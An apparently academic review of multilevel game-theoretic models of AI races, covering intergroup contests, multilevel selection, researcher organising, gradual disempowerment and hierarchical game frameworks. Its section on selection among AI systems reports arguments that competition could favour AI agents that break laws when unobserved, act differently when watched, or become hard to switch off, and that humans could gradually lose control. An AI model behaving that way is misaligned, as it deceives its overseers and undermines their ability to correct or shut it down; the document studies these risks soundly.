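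How well fighting pays depends on a number called decisiveness. When it is 1, a person who fights twice as hard as a teammate gets twice as large a share. When it is 0.25, that person gets only 19 per cent more. For two groups of three, if output is proportional to the time spent producing and all of it is open to capture, Münster's formulas give these average uses of time:

| Decisiveness inside groups | Decisiveness between groups | Fighting teammates | Fighting the other group | Producing |
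|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 67% | 17% | 17% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 44% | 11% | 44% |

Suppose both contests start with a decisiveness of 1 and fighting teammates then becomes less rewarding, perhaps because the groups adopt fairer rules for sharing. People then spend twice as much time fighting the other group. If internal decisiveness stays at 0.25 while the contest between groups becomes more decisive, people also spend less time fighting teammates. Münster calls this the group cohesion effect, and it matches a long-standing finding in psychology and anthropology that outside competition makes groups more cohesive.

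Unlike in Bornstein's game, cohesion here leaves everyone better off. When internal decisiveness falls from 1 to 0.25, people put half of the time they save into production, and each person's income rises from one sixth of a unit to one third. But the total time spent on fighting between groups also rises, from 1 unit to 2. If each unit of this fighting were dangerous enough to cause everyone an expected loss of more than one sixth, and people ignored that loss when choosing how to spend their time, cohesion would leave everyone worse off.

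The trade-off also requires a limited budget. Münster shows that when people compete for a prize of fixed size and can spend as much effort as they like, a change in one contest doesn't affect their effort in the other. A lab's senior researchers have limited time, so a feud between them probably slows the lab down. But if competition with a rival intensifies, investors can pay for more computing power without the feud ending.

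Hausken (2005), in *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models*, finds that fighting within groups depends heavily on where the prize comes from. In one example with two groups of ten, people who must produce whatever they fight over put slightly less effort into fighting teammates than into fighting the other group. If the prize is fixed and comes from outside, they put 180 times as much into fighting teammates, because hardly anyone is willing to make the effort to win it for the group. Hausken (2012), in *On the inappropriateness of collective rent seeking analysis*, argues that models with a fixed prize overstate internal fighting. Many AI race models have a fixed prize, so a modeller who just added employees to one might wrongly conclude that labs spend nearly all their effort on internal fighting.

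Hausken's 2005 paper also lets people move between groups until both are equally attractive. If one group is four times as productive as the other and both are equally good at fighting, the formula implies that the less productive group ends up twice as large (with decisiveness between groups at 1). People leave the productive group because they can get a share of its output from outside. This result depends on both groups' output going into a common pool. A lab keeps most of what it earns, so a productive lab should find it easier to attract staff.

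A group's leaders may also seek conflict with outsiders to keep peace at home. In Münster and Staal's *War with Outsiders Makes Peace Inside* (2005), each group first decides how much effort every member must put into the external contest, and the members then decide how much to fight one another. In the type of contest they model, the groups commit to enough external conflict to prevent any internal conflict. A president who emphasised the threat from a foreign AI programme to hold a divided party together would fit this pattern. Münster and Staal trace the idea to the sixteenth century, but they note that statistical studies have not settled whether leaders behave this way.

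The group can also be a country and its members labs. American labs hire away one another's researchers and compete for the same chips. If the US government merged them into a national project, it could free those resources for the race with China. Yet in the model of export subsidies, several firms from one country produce more than is in that country's interest, and merging them would slow production. The effect of a merger therefore depends on whether labs compete mainly by taking resources from one another or by building faster, and they do some of both.

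### AI staff as players

An economist could object that a lab can be treated as one player because, unlike Bornstein's groups, it pays its members to contribute. Suppose investors pay a bonus of 1.2 for each contribution in the worked example. Contributing then costs 2 and returns 2.2, so even a selfish person contributes. All six people end with 1.2 each, less than the 2 each would have had if nobody had contributed. If the bonus were above 2, staff on both sides would gain from the conflict and investors would pay for it. On this view, wages and equity have already removed most of the free riding that might have slowed a race.

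The objection is convincing for wages, promotions and the threat of dismissal, which depend on what each person does. It is weaker for equity. An engineer who owns 0.01 per cent of a lab and adds $1 million to its value gains $100. Equity probably has more effect on what staff want the lab to do than on how they do their own work. A researcher whose savings are mostly in the lab's shares could lose a lot of money if the lab slowed down, even if their own work barely affects the share price.

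But pay solves the free-rider problem only for racing. Staff who want their lab to slow down face their own free-rider problem, and the lab has little reason to pay them to overcome it. A researcher who refuses to work on a dangerous training run may lose their job, while any reduction in risk benefits everybody, including colleagues who kept quiet and the staff of rival labs. One advantage of a joint declaration, such as the employee statement of July 2026, is that it spreads the burden of acting across many people.

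Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, says that scholars have paid little attention to organising among AI researchers and engineers, probably because skilled, mobile workers with a lot of freedom seem to have little reason to organise. Reis thinks this underestimates them, and cites Haydn Belfield's argument that a coherent culture and a shortage of talent have helped them to campaign. In 2018, Google employees pressed the company to withdraw from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google chose not to renew its contract, but the Pentagon continued the programme with other contractors. Reis also reports some evidence that staff at large AI companies have resisted military work less in recent years.

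Maven shows the limits of organising inside one company. In Bornstein's game, if only A's members hold back, they get −1 each while B's members get 3 each. An association of A's staff that cared only about its own members would therefore vote to contribute. An association covering both groups would vote to hold back, since all six members would then get 2 each. It would still have to stop either group from breaking the agreement, because the members of a group that contributed alone would get 3 each.

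Staff can also leave. In *Prosocial preferences can escalate intergroup conflicts by countering selfish motivations to leave*, Snijder, Gross and colleagues (2024) ran three experiments with 602 people in which members of a group under attack could stay and fight or leave. More people left when leaving was cheaper. Those who cared more about others were more likely to stay, and staying increased the conflict and its costs, even though some of them let their teammates do much of the fighting.

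A researcher who leaves an AI lab can stay in the race by joining a rival. If all six people in Bornstein's game are contributing and one moves from A to B, group B has four contributors and group A has two. The mover's payoff rises from 0 to 2 and each former teammate's falls from 0 to −2, but six people are still contributing. A researcher who gives up AI work entirely does reduce the effort going into the race, but only until the lab finds a replacement. The threat of joining a rival gives researchers leverage to demand more caution or more money, though that leverage will shrink if labs automate more of their research.

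## The civilisational scale: shared losses and selection that no player chooses

When a researcher leaves one lab for a rival, everyone outside the race faces the same danger as before. Humanity as a whole makes no moves in the game, but modellers can still include it. They can count the losses that the players ignore, or they can study selection, a process that changes which companies, governments and institutions survive, whether or not anyone intends the change.

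### Losses that the players leave out

A single-level model can easily include a ledger of shared losses. An externality is a cost that a decision imposes on people other than the one who makes it. Suppose two labs each expect to earn 10 more if both race than if both pace, and racing does 50 in expected harm to the public. Racing leaves the world 30 worse off, but the labs race because their payoffs don't include the harm.

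The shared hazard in race models includes only the losses that fall on the players. A modeller can add the public's losses as one more number without changing the players.

Selection changes the list of players, so a game with a fixed set of players cannot represent it. Suppose companies that race start with a tenth of an industry's capital, and their capital grows by a factor of 1.2 each year relative to that of companies that pace. The racing companies have half the capital after 12 years and 90 per cent after 24, even though no company has changed its policy and no executive has decided that the industry should race.

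### Evolution within and between groups

The evolutionary models of AI regulation described earlier include selection, but mostly within one population of developers. In multilevel selection, evolution acts at once on individuals within groups and on competing groups. Charles Darwin described the idea in *The Descent of Man* (1871), arguing that a tribe whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the common good would defeat most other tribes.

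Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak's *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection* (2006) turns this into a simple condition. A population consists of m groups. A cooperator pays a cost c to give another member of the group a benefit b, while a defector pays nothing. Individuals with higher payoffs have more offspring, who join their parent's group. A group that reaches its maximum size, n, sometimes splits in two, and another group then disappears at random. Defectors do better than cooperators inside any mixed group, but groups with more cooperators grow faster and split more often. Selection favours cooperation overall if

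b/c > 1 + n/m.

With ten groups of up to ten members, a cooperative act must bring a benefit more than twice the cooperator's loss. With a hundred such groups, a benefit just over 1.1 times the loss is enough. Small groups help cooperation because defectors gain less from competition inside them, and having many groups strengthens the effect of competition between groups.

The condition assumes that payoffs have only a small effect on reproduction, that groups rarely split, that nobody moves between groups, and that there are many groups. The last assumption matters most for AI. Cooney, Levin and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups*, give a formula for finite populations in which m − 2 takes the place of m. For groups of ten, with selection equally strong at both levels, the two formulas give these minimum ratios of benefit to cost:

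| Number of groups | Simple condition | Formula for finite populations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 10 |
| 2 | 6 | No ratio is high enough |

The value of 11 that the simple condition gives for a single group is meaningless, because that group has no others to compete with.

Cooney and colleagues also study the case of very many large groups. They write λ for the strength of competition between groups relative to competition within them, and θ for a number that is higher when fewer groups start out almost entirely cooperative. Cooperation survives only if λ is above

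λ* = θ × (a defector's advantage in a group of cooperators) / (a cooperative group's advantage over a group of defectors).

If b = 3, c = 1 and θ = 2, the defector's advantage is 1, the cooperative group's advantage is 2, and the threshold is 1. When λ is below 1, everyone ends up defecting and earns nothing. The average payoff is 1 at λ = 2 and 1.5 at λ = 4. It approaches 2, the payoff in a fully cooperative group, only as competition between groups becomes very strong.

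Even strong competition between groups does not always produce the best result. Suppose two cooperators who meet get in each other's way and each lose 1.5. A group then does best when two thirds of its members cooperate, which gives an average payoff of about 0.67, while a group made up entirely of cooperators averages only 0.5. However strong the competition between groups, the average for the whole population cannot rise above 0.5, a limit that Cooney and colleagues call the shadow of lower-level selection. A group with the ideal mixture does not keep it, because its defectors go on multiplying.

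Rival states may resemble groups that fight one another more than groups that grow and split. *Steady-State and Dynamical Behavior of a PDE Model of Multilevel Selection* (Alexiou and Cooney, 2025) models such conflicts by having the winning group replace the loser with a copy of itself. Cooperation still dies out if competition between groups is too weak. But if the members of each group play a stag hunt, in which cooperation is stable once everyone cooperates, any amount of conflict between groups eventually makes the whole population cooperate. A law that turned a domestic prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt could therefore help a good practice spread abroad as well, provided the practice made the country more successful.

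These results depend on how the modeller represents a group. *Multiscale Structure in Eco-Evolutionary Dynamics* (Stacey, 2015) warns that researchers have modelled multilevel selection in ways that are not all equivalent. *The cancellation effect at the group level* points out that existing models, including Traulsen and Nowak's, assume that every group competes equally hard with every other. This assumption doesn't fit AI companies, because two American labs compete for the same staff and customers, while an American lab and a Chinese one may compete mainly through their governments.

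### Why selection between groups does not favour restraint

In these models, competition among countries need not favour careful ones, because cooperation means helping one's own group. In Bornstein's team game, members cooperate by contributing to the fight. If everyone in one group contributes and the other group stays peaceful, each member of the first group gets 3 and each member of the peaceful group gets −1. If successful groups spread, this kind of selection makes racing more common.

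Adding a shared danger does not help. Suppose that fighting also exposes everyone in both groups to an expected loss of h. The members now get 3 − h and −1 − h, and the gap between them is still 4. The loss also cancels out in Cooney and colleagues' equation, where a type of group becomes more common in proportion to its payoff minus the average payoff of all groups. A loss that is equal for every group lowers both payoffs by the same amount. However large it is, it has no effect on which groups spread, at least until the disaster happens.

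The peaceful group would come out ahead if racing caused accidents that reduced the payoff of each member of the racing group by over 4 more than they reduced the payoff of each member of the peaceful group. Competition between countries could therefore reward precautions against a failure that mostly damages the country responsible, such as an AI system bringing down that country's power grid, but it does not reward precautions against a loss of control that would harm everybody.

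The small number of groups is also unfavourable to cooperation. There are few leading labs and, by most accounts, two leading states in AI. Under the formula for finite populations, no benefit is large enough to make selection favour cooperation when there are only two groups. There is also only one human civilisation. If many civilisations built superintelligence, careful ones might be more common among the survivors, but nobody on Earth could learn from the failures.

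Labs could still undergo something like group selection, because it does not require them to split or die. Cooney and colleagues allow one group to copy another's make-up, and companies can copy a successful rival's methods within months. But they copy what appears to make the rival successful. Other labs may imitate a lab's caution if it wins customers, but they have no commercial reason to do so if it only lowers the risk to the world.

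The individuals in these models have no foresight, whereas people can recognise a danger that has never killed anyone and sign an agreement about it. Restraint at the level of civilisation therefore has to come from deliberate decisions by players at lower levels, which treaties and regulation try to bring about.

### Selection among AI systems

The competing population could also consist of AI systems. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread more than others. AI systems meet all three, because companies build different systems, base new versions on old ones, and abandon those that perform badly. Hendrycks thinks the only remaining question is how strong selection will be. He expects it to be stronger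 if systems change quickly, exist in many varieties and face intense competition.

He then argues that selection will tend to produce selfish systems, meaning ones whose behaviour helps them spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend anything. For example, two AI agents might run a business equally well, but one never breaks the law, while the other breaks it when it is unlikely to get caught. The second has more options, so it will sometimes earn more, and other companies will adopt it. A system that a company can easily switch off is also less likely to last than one its daily operations depend on.

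Hendrycks argues that group selection would not protect people and might make matters worse. It favours a mixed group of humans and AIs only as long as the humans contribute something. After that, groups of AIs alone would do better. Selection between groups also tends to produce kindness within groups and hostility between them, and AI systems would have more in common with one another than with people.

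Laws can change which systems spread. Suppose a law-abiding agent earns 100 and a law-breaking agent earns 110, but regulators catch the law-breaking agent with probability p and impose a fine F. The law-breaking agent is the better investment only if pF is less than 10. If regulators catch one offender in ten, a fine above 100 makes obeying the law more profitable. This is the same remedy as a fine on racing, but here it also affects which systems exist in later years. Hendrycks supports regulation, AI safety research, and international cooperation to reduce competition.

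Hendrycks defines selfishness broadly, which makes his conclusion easier to reach than it looks. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, counts an AI as selfish if it helps people to build AIs that are more intelligent but happen to be harder to understand. That is a real danger, but it is very different from a drive for power. Hendrycks also lists being useful to the user among the traits that help a system to spread. Selection could therefore favour helpful systems or deceptive ones, depending largely on whether buyers can tell them apart. He gives the example of Volkswagen, whose cars polluted less when they detected an emissions test, so a test meant to select clean cars also passed dirty ones.

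The main published objection comes from the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich. In *The Selfish Machine*, they accept that evolution can occur outside biology but argue that it can be more or less Darwinian. Wild animals evolved without anyone guiding the process, whereas AI developers choose what to build, test it, and discard what they dislike. A summary of a talk about the paper, reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, compares this to domestication. People bred dogs to be friendly and obedient, and developers could select AI systems for helpfulness in the same way, even in a highly competitive race.

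Boudry and Friederich concede that AI systems would be dangerous if people let them "go feral", or evolve without human direction. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry also grants that Darwinian selection reliably produces selfish and aggressive creatures and works as well in computers as in living things. The disagreement is therefore mostly about who does the selecting and for how long.

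Hendrycks anticipates the objection and replies that developers under competitive pressure select the systems that keep them in business rather than the ones they would prefer. If a careful developer selects for a gentler system that performs worse, customers will buy a rival's. A developer also cannot easily select against behaviour that a system shows only when nobody is watching.

The comparison with dogs shows that breeders can make an animal reliably loyal, even though its ancestors were wolves. But people have also bred dogs to guard property and to fight, because a dog that threatens strangers can be useful to its owner. A military or a company might likewise select AI systems that obey it perfectly and harm others. Domestication would have succeeded, but the harm would be an externality, and the people harmed would need some way to make the owner take it into account.

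### Institutions that drift from the people they serve

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems have always needed human work and thought. Companies need workers, who then have money to spend on what they want. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent.

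If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, a company that keeps people in charge may lose business to one that does not. Wages then shrink as a share of the economy, and so does the influence of ordinary consumers. States face similar pressure from foreign rivals. They have needed citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gave citizens some power even under dictators, since soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that taxed AI profits and relied on automated police would need far less cooperation from its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and can therefore be less attentive to its people.

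This account of culture relies on multilevel selection. Harmful ideas have always spread, but communities that were damaged too much by their own beliefs tended to lose out to other communities, and the beliefs disappeared with them. This safeguard was weak, and it worked only because ideas needed human hosts. If AI systems write, distribute and respond to much of a society's culture, an ideology could spread even while the people around it did badly.

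The race table with a fine shows how drift can change a game's outcome. In the earlier example, a fine just above 2 was worth imposing if each unit lost the government 1 in political support, but not if each unit lost it 3. Suppose the labs gradually become the state's main source of revenue, and the government's loss per unit of fine rises from 1 to 3. At some point the government stops imposing the fine, although nobody has decided that labs should be free to race. A ledger would still record the harm, but the government would no longer have a reason to act on it. Kulveit and colleagues make their argument in words rather than as a formal game, though Kulveit has elsewhere called for a theory of hierarchical agency that might provide one.

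One objection is that people would notice the drift and correct it, since states have restrained markets before and citizens have restrained states. Owners could keep their income by holding shares in AI companies. Voters could demand that governments share out the profits. Laws could require human approval for important decisions, or tax AI to keep people in work.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that each remedy relies more heavily on an institution that is itself under pressure. If the state supports people who no longer earn wages, it gains economic power over them just as it stops depending on their taxes. Economic power can also influence the institutions meant to restrain it, as when tobacco companies used their wealth to shape both policy and public attitudes. Kulveit and colleagues also cite Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital does not guarantee lasting power during rapid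 growth. English landowners began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

These replies show only that correction could fail. Norway found large oil fields in 1969 and remained a democracy, so a state with a new source of income does not have to abandon its citizens if its institutions are already strong. But Norway still needed its people to work, so it is only a partial test. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume, openly or not, that technological progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. Yet workers who lose their jobs still have votes at first, and they may use them to interrupt that progress.

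Voters and owners have the most power to correct the drift early on, when the harm is smallest and the economy may be growing quickly. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to keep people in control, the most powerful economies may be those whose citizens have the least influence. They expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, and think even these will need international coordination.

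Measurement could settle part of the dispute. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of national output, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and AI's role in courts, policymaking and the security forces. If AI took over much of this work while elections continued to change policy and wages remained the same share of national income, their argument would look much weaker.

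## General frameworks for games with many levels

Two-level bargaining, leader–follower games and team games each connect two levels at a time. Modelling researchers, their labs and the labs' countries in one game requires a more general framework. Several frameworks can handle any number of levels. They differ in whether they treat a group as a player with its own goals or only as the sum of its members' actions.

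### Groups as totals

*Multi-Scale Games* (Jin, Vorobeychik and Liu, 2021) models individuals who form groups, which can form larger groups. A formula determines each group's action from its members' actions, for example by adding them up, so nobody chooses the group's action directly.

An individual's payoff is a sum with one term for each level. With two levels, the payoff of person i in group k is

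uᵢ = u⁽¹⁾(xᵢ, the actions of i's neighbours in the group) + u⁽²⁾(Xₖ, the actions of the groups that k interacts with),

where xᵢ is the person's own action and Xₖ is the group's. One of the paper's illustrations is an employee whose bonus depends partly on how they compare with their co-workers and partly on how the company does against its competitors. A third level just adds a third term. For an AI researcher, the terms could cover the researcher's own job, the lab's position among domestic labs, and the country's position in the world.

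Suppose there are two countries with two labs each, and each lab has three researchers. A researcher who puts in effort x gets

x − x²/2 + (own lab's total effort − the other domestic lab's) + ½ × (own country's total effort − the rival country's).

An extra unit of effort adds 1 to a researcher's payoff through pay, 1 through the lab's lead and 0.5 through the country's lead, and subtracts x, the effort already made. Each researcher therefore stops at an effort of 2.5. Everybody does the same, so the leads cancel and each researcher ends with a payoff of −0.63. With no rivalry between labs or countries, each would choose an effort of 1 and end with a payoff of 0.5.

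The same payoffs give very different answers if somebody else chooses the effort:

| Who chooses | Effort per researcher | Payoff per researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Each researcher | 2.5 | −0.63 |
| Each lab, for its own staff | 5.5 | −9.63 |
| Each country, for its own researchers | 4 | −4 |
| All twelve researchers together | 1 | 0.5 |

A lab counts the benefit of extra effort to all three of its staff, so it puts in more effort than they would if each decided alone. A country counts the benefit to six people but ignores the contest between its two labs, in which one lab's gain is the other's loss. The modeller's choice of player can therefore more than double the predicted speed of the race. Only the first row is a multi-scale game in the paper's sense.

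The framework's main advantage is that computers can use it to solve very large games. In the standard method, players take turns switching to their best reply until nobody wants to change. This is slow in a big game because each player has to consider every other player separately. Jin and colleagues save time by calculating each group's total once and using it for everybody outside the group. Their faster algorithms also treat groups as temporary players. These algorithms penalize any gap between a group's action and its members' total, and keep adjusting until the gap closes.

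In randomly generated three-level games with 8,000 people, the standard method took 696 seconds and the best new one took 3.4 seconds. With 27,000 people, the standard method had not finished after five hours. The best new method solved games with a million people in 877 seconds on a single computer with a six-core processor.

These results may not carry over to AI races. The proofs that the algorithms work assume conditions under which a game has exactly one equilibrium, and the tests used only games that met those conditions. A stag hunt has more than one equilibrium, so the proofs don't cover AI races that take this form, which are the ones where trust matters most.

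A more basic limit is that groups in the model have no interests of their own. Jin and colleagues write that groups are "not actual agents in the game", since only individuals have payoffs. The model can therefore represent a government that wants to stay in power only as individual officials. Everyone in a group also gets the same group-level term in their payoff, so a founder who owns a tenth of a lab gains no more from its lead than a newly hired engineer. All players move at the same time, so the model can't represent a regulator that announces a rule and waits for the labs to respond.

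### Goals at every level

*A Game-Theoretic Approach for Hierarchical Epidemic Control* (Jia, Mate and colleagues, 2021) gives every level its own objective. Its model of pandemic policy has a national government, states and counties. The government announces a policy, the states respond with their own, and then the counties respond to the states. A policy is a number from 0 (a complete lockdown) to 1 (no restrictions). Only the counties' policies take effect, because the government and the states just make recommendations.

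A county tries to minimise

κ × infections + η × the cost of restrictions + γ × (county's policy − state's policy)²,

where the weights κ, η and γ add up to 1. The last term is the price of disobedience, such as a fine, a lawsuit or a damaged reputation. States face a similar price for departing from the government's policy, and each player can have different weights.

Suppose a county gives infections a weight of 0.2, restrictions 0.3 and departures from the state's recommendation γ = 0.5, and that moving from lockdown to normal life would add 0.5 to its infection cost. Each unit of opening up then raises the county's total cost by 0.1 through infections and lowers it by 0.3 through lighter restrictions. This net gain of 0.2 per unit exceeds the marginal penalty until the county is 0.2 above the state's recommendation. If the state recommends 0.4, the county chooses 0.6, so a state that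 wants 0.4 has to recommend 0.2. If γ were 0.05 and the other two weights kept their ratio, the county would lift all its restrictions whatever the state recommended.

In simulations with two states of five counties each, giving states and counties more freedom usually raised the total cost or left it unchanged. The exception was when the government put 80 to 95 per cent of its weight on infections. The best policy then differed from place to place, and local freedom sometimes did better than a uniform national policy.

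Jia and colleagues also found free riding between states. A state where most people had already caught the disease had little to gain from restrictions, so it stayed open, and its less infected neighbour had to be stricter. This happened mainly when states cared little about disobeying the government, and in some settings even a small penalty nearly ended the free riding. The same pattern appeared in a version that used the populations and road traffic of New York and New Jersey, although the infection rates were assumed.

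A modeller could adapt the pandemic game to AI by replacing counties with labs and infections with accidents. The penalty for disobedience would then represent how reluctant a lab is to ignore its government, a factor the single-level race models leave out. But American and Chinese labs answer to different governments, whereas every state in the pandemic game answers to the same one.

*Solving Structured Hierarchical Games Using Differential Backward Induction* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2021) generalises the pandemic game to any number of levels. The players form a tree. The player at the top moves first, the players below see that move and respond, and so on down to the bottom. Each player's payoff depends on its own action, the action of the player directly above it, and the actions of everyone at the bottom.

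The player at the top can be a dummy with only one possible move. A modeller could then put the United States and China side by side below it, with their labs on the next level and the labs' staff at the bottom. Each government would affect the other only through what the staff do. That is reasonable for a race in capability, but it leaves out threats and tariffs. The tree also gives each lab one government, but an American lab that sells in Europe has to satisfy regulators in both places.

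One of the paper's test cases is fairly close to AI safety. A government, three industries and six organisations decide how much to spend on security, and a successful attack on one organisation can spread to others. The new algorithm works upwards from the bottom level, calculating how each player would respond to a slight change in the move made at the level above. It found good approximate solutions within seconds, while an older method that searched a fine grid of possible moves took nearly seven hours. But the new algorithm checks only whether small changes would help, so it can settle on a point where some player would gain from a big change.

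Li and colleagues also assume that the modeller knows every player's payoffs and that all players are fully rational. The first assumption is demanding. In a game like the pandemic one, each government would have one free weight and each lab would have two, so two governments with three labs each would need 14 numbers, not counting any that describe the hazard. Roussel and colleagues' entire model of two states has five numbers. Defenders of single-level models can fairly ask how a modeller would estimate the extra ones.

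### Delegation and composition

A government may fail to control its labs, and labs it does control can still race. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies control and cooperation as separate problems. The players are people, called principals, and AI systems that act for them. In one example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway, worth 6, and a beach road, worth 2. If both take the same road, congestion reduces each car's payoff by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beach road. The motorway is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3 each, although they would average 4 on different roads.

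Sourbut and colleagues take agents' goals as given, whereas in the models of owners who reward their managers for sales, each owner chooses the manager's goals for their effect on a rival. They measure how closely each agent's preferences match its principal's, how well each agent pursues its own preferences, how similar the agents' preferences are, and how well the agents cooperate. They prove an upper bound on the principals' losses that depends on these four measures. In small random games, improving any one of the four helped the principals, and a closer match between agents' and principals' preferences mattered more than the agents' competence.

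They also prove that perfect control can leave principals with almost the worst possible result. Suppose, in a version of the race table, that mutual pacing gives each country 99, racing alone gives 100, mutual racing gives 1 and pacing alone gives 0. Labs that follow their governments' wishes perfectly will race, and each country will get 1 instead of 99. A policy that only made labs more obedient would therefore not prevent this race.

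The framework allows each principal exactly one agent, and principals cannot act for themselves. The United States does not fit this framework because it has several frontier labs and can impose export controls or build AI itself. Sourbut and colleagues list removing both restrictions as future work.

*Compositional Game Theory* (Ghani, Hedges and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to build large games out of small ones, much as programmers build software out of modules. Each module, called an open game, has inputs, such as what the players know at the start, and outputs, such as their moves. A modeller can join two open games in sequence or side by side, and the result is another open game.

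This is difficult because a combination of players may not behave like any of its parts. Ghani and colleagues use the prisoner's dilemma to show that two players who each maximise their own payoff do not together behave like one maximising player. Both race, whereas a single player choosing both moves would pace. Open games therefore do not require every part to maximise.

*Composing games into complex institutions* (Frey, Hedges and colleagues, 2021) applies the method to irrigation in Nepal, where upstream farmers can take so much water that those downstream get none. Some villages have no monitor, some pay an outsider a fixed fee to monitor, and in one arrangement the farmers take turns monitoring. The farmer on duty gets to use an extra field at the far end of the channel, which receives enough water only if everyone upstream has obeyed the rules.

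With three farmers and two choices each, an ordinary payoff table has 8 outcomes. Adding a monitor with two choices makes it 16, and changing the cost of monitoring means rewriting the payoffs for half of them. In the compositional version, the modeller changes only one module. Someone designing inspections for an AI treaty could likewise change one module to compare salaried inspectors with labs that inspect one another. The outcome of one game can also determine which game comes next, which is useful for modelling a lobbying fight over who will write AI law.

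Composition does not make a game easier to solve. Frey and colleagues call it a "representational advance" and say that it overcomes no formal limitation of classical game theory. A large game may still have hundreds of equilibria.

### Agents made of agents

In *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), a dialogue with Anthropic's model Claude, Jan Kulveit argues that AI safety lacks a good formalism for agents composed of other agents, such as companies made up of departments or states made up of citizens. Kulveit, who co-authored *Gradual Disempowerment*, leads a research group that studies systems made up of both humans and AIs (Filan, 2024, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*).

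Kulveit's test for whether a group is an agent comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A company counts as an agent if asking what it wants and believes is a useful way to predict what it will do. A good theory would use the same kind of mathematical object for the company and its employees. It would let them hold different beliefs and have goals about each other, as when a company wants its staff to be more loyal. Kulveit would also like the theory to express what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts.

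The frameworks above meet only some of these requirements. In a multi-scale game, the lab has no goals. In the pandemic game, every level has goals, but the government is a separate player above the counties and is not made up of them. Open games come closest to using one kind of object throughout, because combining them always produces another open game, but it does not produce a player with beliefs.

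Kulveit compares the present to the time before game theory, when knowledge of conflict was scattered across military manuals, gambling and board games. Kulveit hopes for a similar breakthrough that would apply to companies and to minds. For example, an AI system might have one part that tends towards being helpful and another that tends towards being harmless, and a theory could describe how they resolve their conflicts during training.

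Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, is also looking for a theory that applies at every scale. In *Coalitional agency* and later writing, he treats an agent as a coalition of cooperating parts. He prefers "coalitional" to "hierarchical" because a hierarchical theory could have three layers that each do something different, and such a theory wouldn't apply at every scale. Coalitions divide into smaller coalitions, as an alliance divides into countries and a country into provinces.

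A technical objection to Ngo's idea is that a coalition whose members insist on compromise can violate a standard axiom of rational choice, so a modeller cannot always represent it as one player who maximises an expected payoff. The coalition could also collapse if its members picked a leader at random. A defender replied that members do worse by picking a random leader than by compromising. If a compromise gives each of two members 7, while a leader takes 10 and leaves the other with nothing, drawing lots is worth only 5 to each on average. The defender also argued from selection between groups, saying that countries that fall into dictatorship tend to lose out to those that don't, but conceded that the theory still needs much more mathematics.

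Readers of Kulveit's dialogue on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong were divided. One agreed that systems with many agents matter but was not convinced that the hierarchical frame does. This reader thought the useful question was when a modeller can treat a system of agents as a single agent, and sketched a test in which a group has "collective intent" if some goal would make its joint decision the single best one available.

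In the reader's example, two players can each choose heads, tails or a coin toss. If both toss coins, each may have a good reason, such as believing that the other would exploit any definite choice. But no shared goal makes two coin tosses the best joint decision, because an average over four outcomes cannot beat the best of the four. If both choose heads, the pair passes the test, because a shared goal of getting two heads would make that the best joint decision.

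The reader called this model extremely simplistic, and the race table shows one reason why. Two labs that both race also pass the model's test, because a group that wanted a race would choose the same actions. Yet each lab would prefer that both pace, so a test based only on a group's actions cannot show whether the group serves its members.

Another commenter thought that people can describe minds as societies of smaller agents, as the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky did, but that this is rarely useful. On this view, the first human-level AI systems will have components that behave little like agents. Someone replied that such systems will be about as composite as a human mind, and that a higher layer need not be the more powerful one. For example, a university's tea appreciation society is a group agent made up of students, but it is much weaker than they are. An industry association of AI labs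 might be similar. This is a reason not to use structured hierarchical games for every kind of group, because in those games the higher player always moves first.

A further objection was that economists, political scientists and psychologists use mathematics for parts of their subjects and combine many tools to understand the whole. People study countries this way, without one formalism for the whole country.

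Older theories also cover much of what Kulveit wants. Principal–agent theory, the branch of economics behind the delegation models, covers the case of a company that wants more loyal staff. Cooperative game theory deals with which groups form and how they share what they gain. *Exploring Cooperation & Alignment*, a talk from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, recommends one version of it, coalitional skill games, for thinking about groups of AI agents. In these games, each player has some skills, and a group can do a task if its members together have the skills it requires.

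Suppose that training a system is worth 10 and takes both chips and expertise. Lab A has the chips, and labs B and C each have the expertise. A can work with either of them, so if B were to get a share, C could offer A a better deal. The only stable division gives A all 10. The theory explains who joins whom and who profits, but once the group has formed, it represents the group only by its total value. Kulveit's complaint still applies, because that value can't represent the group's beliefs or its disagreements with its members.

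### Scales without players

None of the papers that set out these formal frameworks applies its framework to a race between AI labs or states.

| Framework | Whose goals it includes | Main examples |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-scale games | Individuals only | Companies, criminal organisations |
| Structured hierarchical games | Players at every level | Epidemics, public goods, security |
| Delegation games | People and the AI systems acting for them | Self-driving cars |
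| Compositional games | Any players the modeller chooses | Emissions markets, irrigation |
| Hierarchical agency | Groups and their members | No formal model yet |

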